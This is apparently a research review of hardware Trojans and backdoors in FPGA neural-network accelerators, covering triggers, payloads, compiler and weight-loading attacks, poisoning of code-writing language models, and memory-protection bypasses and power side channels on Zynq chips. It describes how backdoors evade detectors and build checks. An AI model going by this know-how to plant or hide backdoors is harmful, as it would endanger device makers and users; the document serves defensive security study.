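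According to *Filtered Batch Normalization* (2020), some values in VGG-16, a CNN for photographs, lie more than 40 standard deviations from the mean, and the final fully connected layers reach −140. A Gaussian distribution would essentially never produce either. The same paper describes a single filter's outputs as Gaussian apart from these rare outliers, which may be why histograms can look convincingly Gaussian when judged by eye, as Odetola and colleagues judged LeNet's.

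Trained weights are not reliably Gaussian. In *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited* (2021), small networks trained on MNIST had weights with heavier tails than a Gaussian.

A long tail still gives the attacker plenty of rare values to choose from, but it limits how precisely the attacker can tune the trigger. A range that occurs in 3% of all images has about a 5% chance of being absent from 100 validation samples. An attacker who picks a range absent from the samples therefore cannot tell whether the Trojan will fire on 3% of images or never. If the distribution were truly Gaussian, the attacker could calculate the firing rate from the mean and standard deviation.

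Quantisation may be a larger obstacle to the attacker than the shape of the distribution. In one-bit networks like those of Ahmed and colleagues, each element of a feature map has only two possible values, and normally neither is rare. A FeSHI trigger would have to monitor the larger sums inside the layer, before the circuit reduces them to one bit. Nobody appears to have tested this.

### What the Trojans cost on the chip

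All three papers present their Trojans as adding almost no overhead. The results support this for the Input Interception Attack, but the detailed results for the other two show more overhead than their abstracts suggest.

| Attack | Extra resources according to the abstract | Largest increases in the detailed results |
|---|---|---|
| Input Interception Attack | About 2% look-up tables | 2.1% look-up tables, 0.9% flip-flops |
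| SoWaF | Under 2.36% look-up tables, flip-flops and multipliers | 3.2% flip-flops, 285% block memory |
| FeSHI | Up to 2% look-up tables, under 1% overall | 6.83% look-up tables, 2.94% flip-flops, 7.15% latency |

SoWaF's memory figure comes from the third convolutional layer of LeNet, which has 120 filters. The design went from 42 blocks of memory to 162, while its look-up tables fell by 34%. The design tool probably moved the weights from logic to memory so the circuit could read them in either order. Odetola and Hasan treat the drop in look-up tables as compensation for the extra memory, and advise an attacker to choose layers where neither change occurs. One of the three layers they recommend is the first convolutional layer, which the attacker does not receive under their threat model.

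FeSHI's largest latency increase, 7.15%, is only about 0.4 milliseconds, since a clean LeNet takes 596,086 clock ticks, or about 6 milliseconds at 100 MHz. The Trojan that causes it sits in the first layer, and the largest delay in the second convolutional layer is 0.13 milliseconds. The index-wise version watches a single value but takes nearly as much logic as watching all 3,456 (41,465 look-up tables against 41,668), so it mainly saves time.

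The reported resource counts may be unreliable. The Zynq-7020 has 53,200 look-up tables, but Odetola and colleagues list 56,321 for the clean LeNet-3D, and Odetola and Hasan list 118,500 for a clean LeNet. Neither design would fit on the chip, so the figures are probably rough estimates from the high-level synthesis tool.

In the FeSHI results, one LeNet-3D design with a dynamic Trojan is 3% smaller than the clean design, and another has exactly the same number of look-up tables and flip-flops as the clean one. Adding logic should make a design larger, so these results are hard to explain unless the design tool rearranged the rest of the circuit or removed the Trojan as useless.

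The three papers report 42,360, 118,500 and 39,387 look-up tables for a clean LeNet. A difference of a few percent is small compared with this variation, so it hardly matters whether a Trojan's true overhead is 2% or 7%. A buyer with no clean version of the same design for comparison cannot tell that a delivered layer is 5% too large.

### What hiding the first and last layers achieves

The 2021 papers show that a supplier can build a working trigger without the whole network, but the evidence on payloads is more mixed. The table lists tests in which researchers changed LeNet's second convolutional layer without using any other part of the network. Mohammed and colleagues altered the weights on a Raspberry Pi. In *Security Analysis of Capsule Network Inference using Horizontal Collaboration*, Adeyemo, Khalid and colleagues (2021) added random noise to the feature map in software. Each group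 used its own version of LeNet, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

| Change to the second convolutional layer | Source | Accuracy during the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Set 88% of the output values to zero | Odetola and colleagues | 90% loss |
| Reverse the sign of every weight | Mohammed and colleagues | 13.4% |
| Swap the largest and smallest weight in each channel | Mohammed and colleagues | 68.6% |
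| Set 38% of the output values to zero | Odetola and colleagues | 10% loss |
| Add small random noise to 75% of the output values | Adeyemo and colleagues | 98% |
| Increase every weight by 40% | Mohammed and colleagues | 100% |

A supplier that knows only the outsourced layers has to make a large change to be sure of ruining the network's output, because small changes in a middle layer mostly disappear in the later ones. When Adeyemo and colleagues added noise to either of LeNet's convolutional layers, accuracy stayed at 98% or 99%, but the same kind of noise in the final dense layer reduced it to about 5%. An integrator that builds the last layer itself keeps the supplier out of the layer where a small disturbance does the most harm.

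An attacker who knows only the outsourced layers also has less information to work with. Adeyemo and colleagues repeated the test with an attacker who knew all the layers after its own. This attacker used the fast gradient sign method, which calculates whether to raise or lower each value to increase the network's error most. In LeNet's second convolutional layer, the attack left accuracy at 85.5%. The effect was much larger in the first layer of a capsule network, a different design that also tracks the positions of features. Random noise left its accuracy at 92% or more, while the calculated noise reduced it to 8.9%. Adeyemo and colleagues do not give the size of the calculated noise, so part of the gap could come from a stronger disturbance. Still, knowing the later layers probably lets an attacker do the same damage with a smaller disturbance.

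FeSHI's calibration depends on access to the complete network, which its assumed attacker does not have. Odetola and colleagues found that a 50% accuracy loss requires erasing 63% of the second layer's values, but they found this by running the whole network and measuring its accuracy. A malicious supplier would have to erase nearly all of those values to be sure of the loss, or recognise LeNet from the layer shapes and train a copy for calibration.

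Hiding the last layers also prevents the supplier from choosing the wrong answer. SoWaF and FeSHI can only make the answer unreliable.

Without the first layer, the supplier cannot work out which picture would produce the rare value, so it does not control when the Trojan fires. Amgain and colleagues also use unusually high values inside the network as a trigger, but their attacker has tampered with the model so that a chosen input produces them. Their attack would be much more useful than FeSHI to a thief who wants a camera to misread one particular number plate, because FeSHI would misread plates at random. Once the product is on sale, the supplier may still gain control of the trigger by buying a unit and testing pictures on it to find one that reliably gives the wrong result.

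Keeping the first and last layers in-house is therefore worth doing, mainly because it makes attacks less precise, but it does not make the layers in between trustworthy.

### Larger and newer networks

LeNet dates from the 1990s, and both datasets in these papers consist of small images in ten classes. No published work, even from 2025 or 2026, appears to have repeated SoWaF or FeSHI on a larger network. Ahmed and colleagues, writing in September 2026, still test on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and leave input-dependent triggers for future work.

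One Trojan increased look-up table use by up to 6.71% in a small digit classifier but by no more than 2.50% in a larger photograph classifier, because the added logic stayed small while the network grew. SoWaF and FeSHI would probably also be harder to detect by their size in larger networks.

A feature map in a modern network can have hundreds of thousands of values, so a layer-wise trigger would have to use a far rarer range than in LeNet, and 100 samples provide little information about ranges that rare. A trigger that monitors one value avoids this problem and works the same way in a network of any size.

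There is better evidence that middle layers of larger networks are vulnerable to a payload. When Mohammed and colleagues reversed the signs of the weights in a single convolutional layer of AlexNet, its accuracy fell to between 10.9% and 36.8%. Swapping only the largest and smallest weights in each channel of the fourth convolutional layer reduced accuracy to 10.9%.

Liu, Wang and Chang (2019), in *Vulnerability analysis on noise-injection based hardware attack on deep neural networks*, studied more modern families, including ResNet and DenseNet. Disturbing as little as 0.1% of a layer's values, or one value per channel, could change the prediction, and more than 65% of the computational layers had this weakness. They also found that more accurate networks were more easily disturbed in certain internal layers. A supplier of one block could not compare layers in this way, but it might not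 need to if most layers are weak. These results suggest LeNet's tolerance of small changes is a poor guide to the networks a maker would use today.

Recent work on related attacks has focused on the data that devices pass to each other. *SHEATH* (Asif, Kazmi and colleagues, 2024) assumes that an attacker controls one device in a horizontal collaboration and adds noise to its feature maps. It tests LeNet, MiniVGGNet and a small custom CNN, which are hardly larger than the networks in earlier work.

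They call the noise stealthy because it barely changes the statistics, but their figures only partly support this. With noise in half of the values, the mean of their own network's feature map rose by about half, from 0.87 to 1.30, while the standard deviation rose from 1.42 to 1.49. With noise in 5% of the values, the mean rose by only 5%, which would be much harder to notice.

*Noise-Aware Misclassification Attack Detection in Collaborative DNN Inference* (2026) covers a network split between a small device and a nearby server. The attacker has no access to the server's part of the network, but trains a generative model that alters the features sent to the server and causes wrong predictions. This suggests that an attacker who sees only the features in the middle of a network may be able to do more than erase or shuffle them. However, the attack runs in software on transmitted data, so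 it does not show whether such logic would fit inside an outsourced FPGA layer.

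## Trojans that reach the output layer, the weights or the build tools

A supplier that builds only middle layers can make a network's answers unreliable, but it cannot easily choose which wrong answer the device gives. To do that, an attacker needs access to the final layer, the weights of the whole network, or the software that generates the circuit. Some of these attacks still work when the integrator builds the first and last layers itself.

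### FINN-Tro: a counter in the final layer

Ahmed and colleagues assume that an attacker has altered FINN, the open-source compiler that generates C++ from a trained model. The attacker could be a rogue employee on the development team or someone who controls a component that FINN depends on. The attacker never sees the training images or the trained model.

The altered compiler adds logic to the code for the final layer without changing the weights. As in the simplified digit reader, a counter controls when this logic alters the class scores. In the tests, the Trojan acted on every fifth image or on every image from the fifth onwards. It raised the score of class 3 so that class 3 always scored highest, swapped the scores of two classes, or lowered the score of class 3.

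| Payload | When it acts | Accuracy on digits (MNIST) | Accuracy on photographs (CIFAR-10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean design) | | 92.96% | 84.19% |
| Raise the score of class 3 | Every fifth image | 76.20% | 69.80% |
| Raise the score of class 3 | From the fifth image on | 10.12% | 10.00% |
| Swap two scores | Every fifth image | 89.67% | 81.38% |
| Swap two scores | From the fifth image on | 74.74% | 68.97% |
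| Lower the score of class 3 | Every fifth image | 91.43% | 83.29% |
| Lower the score of class 3 | From the fifth image on | 84.33% | 78.84% |

The accuracy loss is easy to predict. If the Trojan forces class 3 on every fifth digit, the other 80% of digits keep the clean accuracy of 92.96%, and the forced ones are right about one time in ten. The expected accuracy is therefore 0.8 × 92.96 + 0.2 × 10, or about 76.4%, close to the measured 76.20%. The attacker can make this estimate without the trained model, whereas a supplier using FeSHI needs the whole network to calibrate its payload.

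The harm can also be hard to see in overall accuracy. When a Trojan permanently lowers the score for class 3 in CIFAR-10, which is the cat, the classifier almost never reports a cat but loses only about five points of accuracy. In a security camera, the class it fails to report could be a person.

The Trojan added at most 6.71% more look-up tables and 7.49% more flip-flops. All six infected digit designs drew slightly less power than the clean one, so a power reading would not have revealed them.

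### Why FINN's own check passed the Trojan

At selected steps in converting a model to a bitstream, FINN can run the intermediate network and compare its output with a stored correct answer. According to FINN's *Getting Started*, the user enables these checks.

Each run of the check uses a single input and resets the design, so the counter never reaches five, no matter how many different images the user tries. This kind of check works for the accidental errors it is presumably meant to catch, such as a wrong weight, because they show up on the first image.

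An ordinary accuracy test on the finished board would expose the Trojan as tested. Ahmed and colleagues measured the damage by running batches of 1,000 images, and any integrator who did the same would have seen it. They point out that an attacker could choose a larger count or a smaller change to the scores, and most test runs would end before reaching a count in the millions. They did not try a FINN check that feeds in several images without a reset, and they leave verification tools for future work.

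The Trojan is visible in the generated C++. An integrator that runs FINN itself could compile the same model with a second, independently obtained copy of the compiler and compare the generated code. Some differences may be harmless, but a counter next to the class scores should stand out. This comparison fails if both copies rely on the same corrupted component, and it cannot detect Trojans that enter when the tools write the bitstream.

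Whether the in-house split stops FINN-Tro depends on whose compiler the attacker has altered. A supplier with a corrupted copy builds only middle layers, so the Trojan never reaches the class scores. If the integrator's copy is corrupted, the Trojan ends up in the layer that the integrator trusts most and probably tests least. The integrator can avoid using FINN for the last layer by running it as software on the device's processor.

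The counter works in any layer and can be built without knowledge of the network, so a supplier could combine it with FeSHI's payload in a middle layer. The attacker could no longer choose which wrong class the network outputs, but the Trojan would pass the same check.

### Other build tools

FINN is one of several tools an attacker could corrupt. According to Ahmed and colleagues, Bhuekar (2025) demonstrated an attack on designs from Gemmini, another accelerator generator, in which hidden instructions trigger changes to the model's parameters.

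Language models that write hardware code are a newer risk. *LLMs for Secure Hardware Design and Related Problems* (2026) describes RTL-Breaker, a research framework that poisons the public code used to train such models. A rare word in the prompt, such as "secure" or "robust", then makes the model write a hardware Trojan or an inferior circuit. One example is an adder that gives correct sums but takes longer, so checking only its outputs would not reveal the flaw.

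*Semantic Consensus Decoding* (2026) proposes a defence that works while the language model generates code and needs no retraining. It assumes that attackers will hide the trigger word outside the prompt's description of what the circuit should do. The defence remained effective when 1% to 10% of the training data was poisoned, but the paper leaves triggers inside that description for future work. An integrator who uses a language model to write the in-house layers gets no protection from the split, because the Trojan would be in those layers.

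An attack can work even through an unaltered compiler. Neural network compilers merge and reorder calculations to save time, which changes how numbers round. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, measured differences of about a millionth or less between networks before and after compilation. They designed networks that magnify these differences, so that a hidden trigger has no effect in the original but controls the answer in the compiled version.

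The attack succeeded on every triggered input across six networks and three compilers, and four detectors flagged none of the uncompiled models. Chen and colleagues also examined 100 popular models with no known tampering, and in 31 of them found inputs whose classification changed after compilation. The two highest scores for these inputs are almost equal.

The tests used processors and graphics cards, not FPGAs. Quantising a network for an FPGA usually changes the numbers far more, as it did with LeNet, so a similar attack is plausible there. This attacker supplies the trained model and needs no access to the hardware. An integrator that starts from a downloaded model could therefore carry the backdoor into its own layers.

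### HAMLOCK: half in the weights, half in the circuit

A backdoored model gives the attacker's chosen answer whenever the input contains a particular pattern, such as a small square stuck on a road sign. Most backdoors are entirely in the weights, where a careful buyer may find them. *HAMLOCK*, by Amgain and colleagues, splits the backdoor between the weights and the accelerator. The attack changes the weights of one to three neurons so that they produce unusually high values when a 3 × 3 pixel square appears in the image. The model alone still classifies the image correctly. Extra logic in the accelerator monitors a few bits of those values and, when they are high enough, raises the score of the attacker's chosen class.

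The tests covered LeNet on digits and two larger networks on photographs, traffic signs and the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. The one-neuron version succeeded on every image with the square. The three-neuron version, which spreads the change over randomly chosen layers, succeeded on 93% to 100%. When the same altered models ran on clean hardware, at most 0.6% of the images with the square were classified as the chosen class. Accuracy on ordinary images fell most on ImageNet, by up to 2.8 points, and much less on digits.

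The attack needs little data. Tuning the three-neuron version with 100 images gave a success rate of about 94% on CIFAR-10, and tuning it with five images gave 70%.

Amgain and colleagues tried several defences and compared the results with those for DFBA, an earlier backdoor that is only in the weights. The table gives detection as AUC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Defence | How it works | Result against HAMLOCK | Result against DFBA |
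|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse and MNTD | Examine the model for a patch that changes the answer, or for unusual weights | Missed it every time | Missed it every time |
| IBD-PSC and TED | Use access to the model's internals to find images that contain a trigger | AUC 0.47 to 0.51 | AUC 0.89 to 1.0 |
| STRIP and BBCal | Find such images from inputs and outputs alone | AUC 0.37 to 0.60 | AUC 0.4 to 0.63 |
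| Fine-tuning and pruning | Retrain the model or remove neurons | Attack still succeeds on 89.5% to 100% | Not reported |

Only IBD-PSC and TED give different results for the two attacks, so the evidence that HAMLOCK is stealthier is narrower than the number of defences suggests. These two tests also ran on the software model without the altered hardware, so there was no wrong answer to detect. STRIP and BBCal are more informative for a buyer because Amgain and colleagues also ran them on the complete system. According to the abstract, the attack evades defences without any special adaptation, but the researchers did adjust the one-neuron version to survive pruning.

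The hardware evidence is much weaker, because the team only synthesised the circuit for a 45-nanometre custom chip and did not put it on an FPGA. They estimate that the circuit adds at most 0.10% to the area. In the smallest accelerator, the estimated increase in power use is 3.39% for the three-neuron version and 1.14% for the one-neuron version. In the other accelerators, it is at most 0.05%.

Amgain and colleagues call the Trojan undetectable, but they ran no hardware tests. They argue that testers could never try enough inputs to reach the rare internal state, and that normal variation between manufactured chips would hide such a small circuit from power measurements. The first argument is reasonable for a tester who does not know about the square. The second matters less to a buyer of a bitstream, because manufacturing variation affects the chip but not the file. A co-author later said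 in Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight* that checking the finished silicon and monitoring the model while it runs could provide an effective defence.

The trigger also relies on 32-bit floating-point numbers, which use eight bits to record a value's rough size. A similar trigger could probably check the highest bits of the 8-bit values common on small FPGAs, but it would have as much difficulty with one-bit networks as FeSHI does.

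Keeping the last layer in-house blocks HAMLOCK as published, because the added circuit has to reach the class scores. Withholding the first layers also makes the attack harder to prepare, because the supplier could not run images with the square through the network to find suitable neurons.

This protection weakens if the integrator starts from a public model. In one of the two scenarios Amgain and colleagues consider, the attacker publishes the altered model and also builds the hardware for it. Such an attacker already knows the first and last layers, and light retraining may not change them much. The attacker still could not alter the scores directly, but might be able to disturb a middle layer so that the later layers produce the answer the attacker wants. Amgain and colleagues did not test this.

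### Evil from Within: swapping weights as they load

FINN builds a separate circuit for each layer of one network. Other accelerators run any network by loading the weights and instructions for one layer at a time. The designer of such an accelerator does not know which model customers will run, so cannot build in a backdoor for a particular one. *Evil from Within* (Warnecke, Speith and colleagues, 2023) solves this problem with a Trojan that does nothing until someone programs it.

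This Trojan sits in the DPU, a commercial accelerator design from Xilinx. The attacker gets the altered design into a product, then obtains a device, extracts its trained model, and works out a small set of weight changes that create a backdoor. Once the Trojan holds the new weights, it detects when the accelerator loads the old ones by their memory addresses and substitutes the new values. The model stored on the device does not change, so a cryptographic check of the file still passes.

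The demonstration used VGG-16, a large CNN, trained to recognise German traffic signs. The team had no training data for the backdoor and took 30 photographs of stop signs in their own city. A square patch covering 6.25% of the image made the network classify a stop sign as a right-of-way sign. In software, changing seven weights gave a 90% success rate. On the FPGA, where the weights have 8 bits, 30 changes gave 78.15%, and the rate levelled off at about 83% after 40 changes.

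With 30 weights changed, the Trojan enlarged the accelerator by 0.24% and added no clock cycles. Quantisation had already reduced the clean network's accuracy from 97.43% to 94.49%, and the backdoored versions stayed at about 94%, so their accuracy would not raise suspicion. The paper gives the 30 weights as 0.069% of the parameters, but this appears to be their share of the last layer's roughly 44,000 weights. The whole network has many millions, so their share of it is far smaller.

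The attack requires a lot of access. Warnecke and colleagues say it is within reach of states and multinational corporations, and they suggest that an attacker might put the Trojan in every car of a model but activate it only in selected ones. They did not demonstrate the whole sequence, since they loaded the new weights by updating the bitstream instead of building a hidden channel for programming the Trojan in the field. An attacker who can already update a device's bitstream could replace the whole design.

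An integrator could stop the published attack by computing the last layer on its own circuit or processor, because all 30 changes are in that layer and its weights would never pass through the Trojan. But this attacker extracts the model from a finished device, which contains every layer, and could then look for weights to change in the outsourced layers. Warnecke and colleagues changed only the last layer, so their results do not show how many changes that would take.

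They suggest one countermeasure suited to this Trojan in particular, which is to change the order in which the device sends weights to the accelerator. The Trojan could then no longer find the weights to replace. This would prevent the attack without revealing the Trojan, but they did not test it.

### Recent attacks on other accelerators

A Trojan can also change weights slowly. In *Tiny Changes, Big Drops*, Grimsholm, Westergren and colleagues built six Trojans that gradually degrade LeNet on a Zybo Z7-20, a small board of the same class as the PYNQ-Z1. Accuracy fell as low as 15.2%, and the Trojans added at most 136 look-up tables, about 0.30%. According to IEEE's *hidden weaknesses the new frontier of ml hardware security*, the researchers expect future attackers to prefer this approach because a slow decline is harder to recognise than a sudden failure. A layer could therefore pass its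 tests on delivery and be much less accurate a year later.

Grimsholm and colleagues choose which weights to change by calculating how much a small change in each one affects the network's error. A supplier of middle layers cannot do this calculation because it requires the later layers and the correct labels. The supplier could instead change the largest weights, guessing that they matter most, but the weight swaps that Mohammed and colleagues tried on LeNet suggest that this does less damage than a targeted attack.

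*Input-Triggered Hardware Trojan Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) covers networks whose neurons communicate through short pulses instead of ordinary numbers. The Trojan uses 62 look-up tables and makes one neuron in the first layer fire constantly. Accuracy on a task with four card symbols fell from 85% to 25%, the same as guessing. Keeping the first layer in-house would prevent this version, but the attack may also work in other layers. The reported FPGA test covers only one position.

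Ahmed and colleagues cite Dharavath and colleagues' *Stealthy Hardware Trojans in AI Accelerators* (2026) as evidence that accelerators for transformers, the networks behind language models, are also vulnerable. They report severe accuracy loss and very low overhead for this group of attacks. The newer design may therefore be no safer for an integrator that outsources the middle of a transformer.

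They also list ShrinkBox among attacks on accelerators, but it does not involve a hardware Trojan. *ShrinkBox* (Shahzad, Hanif and colleagues, 2025) poisons the training data of a network that draws boxes around cars. With 4% of the eligible training examples altered, a visible patch on a car made the network draw the box too small in 96% of cases. A driver-assistance system that judges distance from box size then overestimates how far away the car is, and its average error on such cars rose from 1.67 to 5.51 metres. Shahzad and colleagues ran everything on a graphics processor. The in-house split makes no difference here because the integrator would train the backdoor into its own model.

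### The attacks compared

For comparison, the table includes FeSHI and SoWaF, which need only the outsourced layers. "As published" means that the split blocks the version the researchers tested, though a variant might still work.

| Attack | Access needed | Trigger | Payload | Measured effect | Does the in-house split block it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FeSHI | Middle layers and validation feature maps | Rare value in a feature map | Sets part of the feature map to zero | 90% accuracy loss when it erases 88% of LeNet's second convolutional layer | No |
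| SoWaF | Middle layers and validation feature maps | Rare value at one position | Uses filters in the wrong order | Fires on 2.5% to 4.5% of images; accuracy not measured | No |
| FINN-Tro | Compiler that builds the last layer | Number of images processed | Changes class scores | Accuracy from 92.96% to 10.12% on digits | Only if the integrator's own compiler is clean |
| Compiler-activated backdoor (Chen and colleagues) | Trained model | Sign in the input | Rounding differences activate a backdoor | 100% success after compilation | No |
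| HAMLOCK | Weights and the circuit that produces the scores | Small square in the image | Raises the score of a chosen class | 93% to 100% success | Yes, as published |
| Evil from Within | Accelerator design, then the trained model and a way to program the device | Patch in the image | Replaces weights during loading | 78.15% success with 30 weights | Yes, as published |
| Gradual weight changes (Grimsholm and colleagues) | Accelerator design and the whole network | Not given in the abstract | Changes the most sensitive weights over time | Accuracy down to 15.2% | Partly: the supplier cannot rank the weights |
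| Spiking-network Trojan | First layer, as tested | Particular input | Makes one neuron fire constantly | Accuracy from 85% to 25% | Yes, as published |
| ShrinkBox | Training data | Patch on a car | Shrinks the box around the car | Distance error from 1.67 to 5.51 metres | No |

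## What an untrusted bitstream can reach on a shared device

The attacks described so far change the network's answer. Because an outsourced layer is a circuit inside a working device, it may also be able to read the device's memory, disturb the logic beside it or stop the device, depending on its connections. Building the last layer in-house gives little protection against wrong answers if the supplier's circuit can overwrite that layer's results.

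### Three ways to combine the designs

A full bitstream configures all the programmable logic on the chip. If the integrator's own layers are also in that logic, the supplier needs a copy of them to build the file, and so knows as much as a firm that builds the whole network. A full bitstream from a supplier is more plausible when the integrator runs its first and last layers as software on the chip's processor. The supplier then controls all the programmable logic and every connection from it to main memory.

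A partial bitstream places the supplier's layer only in a reserved region, and the integrator's design determines which wires enter that region. However, design tools normally build a partial bitstream against the finished surrounding design, so an integrator that sends this design to the supplier also reveals its own layers. The integrator can avoid this by buying the layer as a netlist and building the partial bitstream itself.

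The integrator can also give each supplier a separate FPGA, which exchanges only feature maps with the integrator's own chip.

| Arrangement | Where the integrator's layers run | What the supplier's circuit shares with them |
|---|---|---|
| Full bitstream | In software on the same chip | Main memory and power supply |
| Partial bitstream | In the surrounding logic or in software | Power supply, and main memory if the integrator connects it |
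| Separate FPGA | On another chip | The link that carries feature maps |

### Reading and writing main memory

The FPGA logic on a Zynq chip can contain bus masters, circuits that start their own reads and writes of main memory. In *How to break secure boot on FPGA SoCs through malicious hardware*, Jacob, Heyszl and colleagues (2017) attacked a Zynq-7000, the family that includes the Zynq-7020. Their FPGA design interfered with secure boot, so the processor started software from a malicious network source instead of the signed kernel. The attack works because the processor and the logic share a memory bus. Jacob and colleagues consider it realistic because device makers often buy hardware designs from outside without reviewing their security.

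A neural network device may be an easier target. If the last layer runs as software, its weights and the class scores are in main memory. A supplier's circuit with write access could change either and so pick the specific wrong answer the network gives, which FeSHI and SoWaF cannot do. The circuit would have to find their addresses, but it could search memory for them. It could also copy camera images, passwords and the weights of the in-house layers.

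How well a chip limits an untrusted bitstream's access depends on its generation. Gross, Jacob and colleagues (2021) compare two generations in *Breaking TrustZone memory isolation and secure boot through malicious hardware*, and the newer Zynq UltraScale+ has several protection units that the Zynq-7000 lacks. A system memory management unit (SMMU) restricts the addresses that other hardware can use. Eight memory protection units check each request against a list of permitted senders, and a peripheral protection unit does the same for control registers.

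Both generations support Arm TrustZone, which separates secure memory from normal memory. But circuits in the logic label their own requests as secure or normal, so a hostile circuit can label its requests as secure.

Gross and colleagues got past the newer protection on a ZCU102 development board. They hid malicious logic in an accelerator that was supposed to use only 100 megabytes of shared memory, a limit they had set with Xilinx's configuration tool. The accelerator used the accelerator coherency port, the fastest connection to memory, which bypasses the SMMU. Only the memory protection units were left to check its requests, and they identify the sender of each request by a number. The tool had set them to ignore the last six bits of that number, so they treated a request from the accelerator, numbered 144 for example, as 128, the number for the processor's first core, and let it through.

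In one attack, the hidden logic disabled the signature check on trusted programs. In another, it copied the 8 megabytes of secure memory, which contained an encryption key. It also wrote the attacker's key data into one-time fuses that control secure boot, so the device would accept the attacker's software if the attacker could get it onto the device.

The researchers fixed the settings by hand. They also recommend clearing the cache whenever the processor leaves secure mode, because requests for cached data never reach the memory protection units. Xilinx acknowledged the problems and now advises care with this port in its documentation. The logic's connections to memory pass through the SMMU, except for this port and another called ACE. An integrator can therefore get protection on an UltraScale+ chip by avoiding those two ports, but needs to test that protection.

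Data left in memory are a further risk. According to *Resurrection Attack* (2024), these chips do not clear memory automatically, and an attacker who gets around the protection settings can reconstruct information from earlier programs. An integrator should therefore erase images and weights from shared memory once the device no longer needs them.

### Disturbing neighbouring logic

All the logic on an FPGA draws on the same power supply. When many parts of a circuit switch rapidly at once, the voltage drops and neighbouring circuits slow down. If they cannot finish within a clock tick, they store wrong values. Attackers usually cause this with ring oscillators, loops of logic that switch back and forth as fast as the chip allows. *Hacking the Fabric* (Chaudhuri, Nassar and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier experiments which found that oscillators using less than 12% of a chip's look-up tables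 could cause excessive voltage swings.

Chaudhuri and colleagues used oscillators on a PYNQ-Z1 to corrupt partial bitstreams while they loaded. The oscillators had to run for only a few milliseconds, but the damage stayed in the configured circuit until the next reconfiguration. One corrupted bitstream configured a multiply-and-add unit, the basic part of a neural network accelerator. After 1,000 steps, the unit's running total was 7,673, about a quarter of the correct value.

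The researchers loaded three small designs that blink the board's lights. They did this 200 times, and the attack damaged only one of the three. They also had to switch off the checksum that Xilinx's tools include by default. With the checksum on, the loader rejected the damaged file and the others waiting with it, so the attack caused only a denial of service.

The size of the attacking circuit is unclear. Chaudhuri and colleagues say that loading fails when the oscillators use as little as 15% of the chip's look-up tables, or about 8,000. But they also say they used 50,000 oscillators. At one table each, those would fill 94% of the tables.

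An integrator with a single outsourced region faces little risk from this version, because its own layers are already in place when the supplier's file arrives. With two suppliers, the first region to load could damage the second while the second is loading. Ordinary voltage attacks on running circuits are still possible in both cases.

### Measuring neighbouring logic

A circuit can also monitor its neighbours through the shared power supply. A time-to-digital converter (TDC) measures how far a signal travels along a chain of logic in a fixed time. The signal slows when other circuits draw more current, so a TDC in one region can record activity in another.

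Etim, Erol and Szefer (2026), in *ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks on ML Accelerators in Shared FPGAs*, put a power sensor on a PYNQ-Z2 FPGA board beside a circuit that computed one filter of a neural network's first convolutional layer. The sensor used less than 7% of the FPGA's logic. They used its readings to reconstruct the 224 × 224 pixel colour images the filter was processing.

The test conditions favoured the attacker. Etim and colleagues slowed the filter to 25 MHz, amplified its power use, took about a million readings per image and ran no other circuits on the chip. Their best pictures depend on what they call an idealised assumption, that power use follows pixel brightness. Where the readings gave only shades of grey, a machine learning model supplied plausible colours. The first layer of VGG-16 has 64 filters, and running many of them at once would probably make the readings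 harder to interpret.

One tested defence replaced each pixel value with a similar one containing a different number of 1 bits. It reduced the accuracy of the victim's network more than that of the attacker's, and an attacker who retrained on the altered images recovered some of the lost accuracy.

Etim and colleagues write about cloud servers, although they acknowledge that Amazon still assigns each FPGA to one customer at a time. An AIoT device that runs a supplier's layer beside its own already shares its FPGA. An integrator that keeps the first layer in-house to protect its users' images could therefore still leak them to the supplier's layer on the same FPGA.

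An accelerator's structure can also leak through its power use. In *Side-Channel Extraction of Dataflow AI Accelerator Hardware Parameters*, Lomet, Salvador and colleagues (2025) used FINN to build eight versions of a digit-reading CNN on a PYNQ-Z2, varying how many calculations ran in parallel and whether numbers had four or six bits. They recorded 800 power traces from each version and trained a simple classifier on most of them. The classifier identified a version's settings with more than 95% accuracy from one new trace, and almost every time from the average of four. The processor was running Linux, which makes the test more realistic than one on an idle chip.

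This attack did not recover any weights, and the attacker knew the build tool, the network and the eight possible versions in advance. The results mainly help an attacker prepare to extract weights from power traces, which usually requires knowing how the circuit arranges its arithmetic.

*Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis* (2026) reviews an attack that extracted weights from a grid of multipliers on an FPGA. It also notes that one method for recovering filter weights worked only for filters with a single input and output channel, which excludes most layers in practical CNNs. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026) describes an attack on a commercial Xilinx accelerator that used power and electromagnetic measurements to target the network's structure, weights and inputs.

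A supplier already has the weights of its own layers, so the weights at risk are the integrator's. If those are in unprotected main memory, reading them directly is far easier than inferring them from voltage measurements. Voltage measurements become the more serious threat once the integrator has blocked access to that memory.

### Stopping the device

A supplier's layer can stop a device by returning no output. Software on the processor can detect this with a time limit and reload the region. Voltage attacks are harder to recover from because they can crash the whole chip, including the processor that would run the recovery software. A hostile bus master can also block memory traffic. According to *TrustToken, a Trusted SoC solution for Non-Trusted Intellectual Property (IP)s* (2022), earlier researchers caused a significant denial of service by changing only the TrustZone signals.

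A device that has to keep running therefore needs a watchdog, a timer circuit outside the FPGA that restarts the chip when it stops responding. Restarting does not help if the malicious layer loads again each time, so the device also needs a fallback, such as a slower software version of the layer.

### Containing the supplier's circuit

The integrator can limit the supplier's region to an input stream, an output stream, a clock and a reset, and use its own circuit to move feature maps to and from main memory. The accelerators that Lomet and colleagues tested already work in much the same way. They keep all their weights on the chip and use one circuit to transfer inputs and outputs. At one value per clock tick, moving the 1,120 input and output values of LeNet's second convolution and pooling block takes about 0.2% of the time that a clean LeNet needs to process an image. The weights of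 larger layers may not fit on the chip, and the integrator's circuit would then have to stream them in too.

A stream-only connection also makes spying less useful. Lomet and colleagues collected about 129,000 sensor readings per trace. A circuit in that LeNet block that hid one bit in each of the 256 output values would need about 4,000 images to send out one trace at eight bits per reading. The attacker would also need access to the feature maps.

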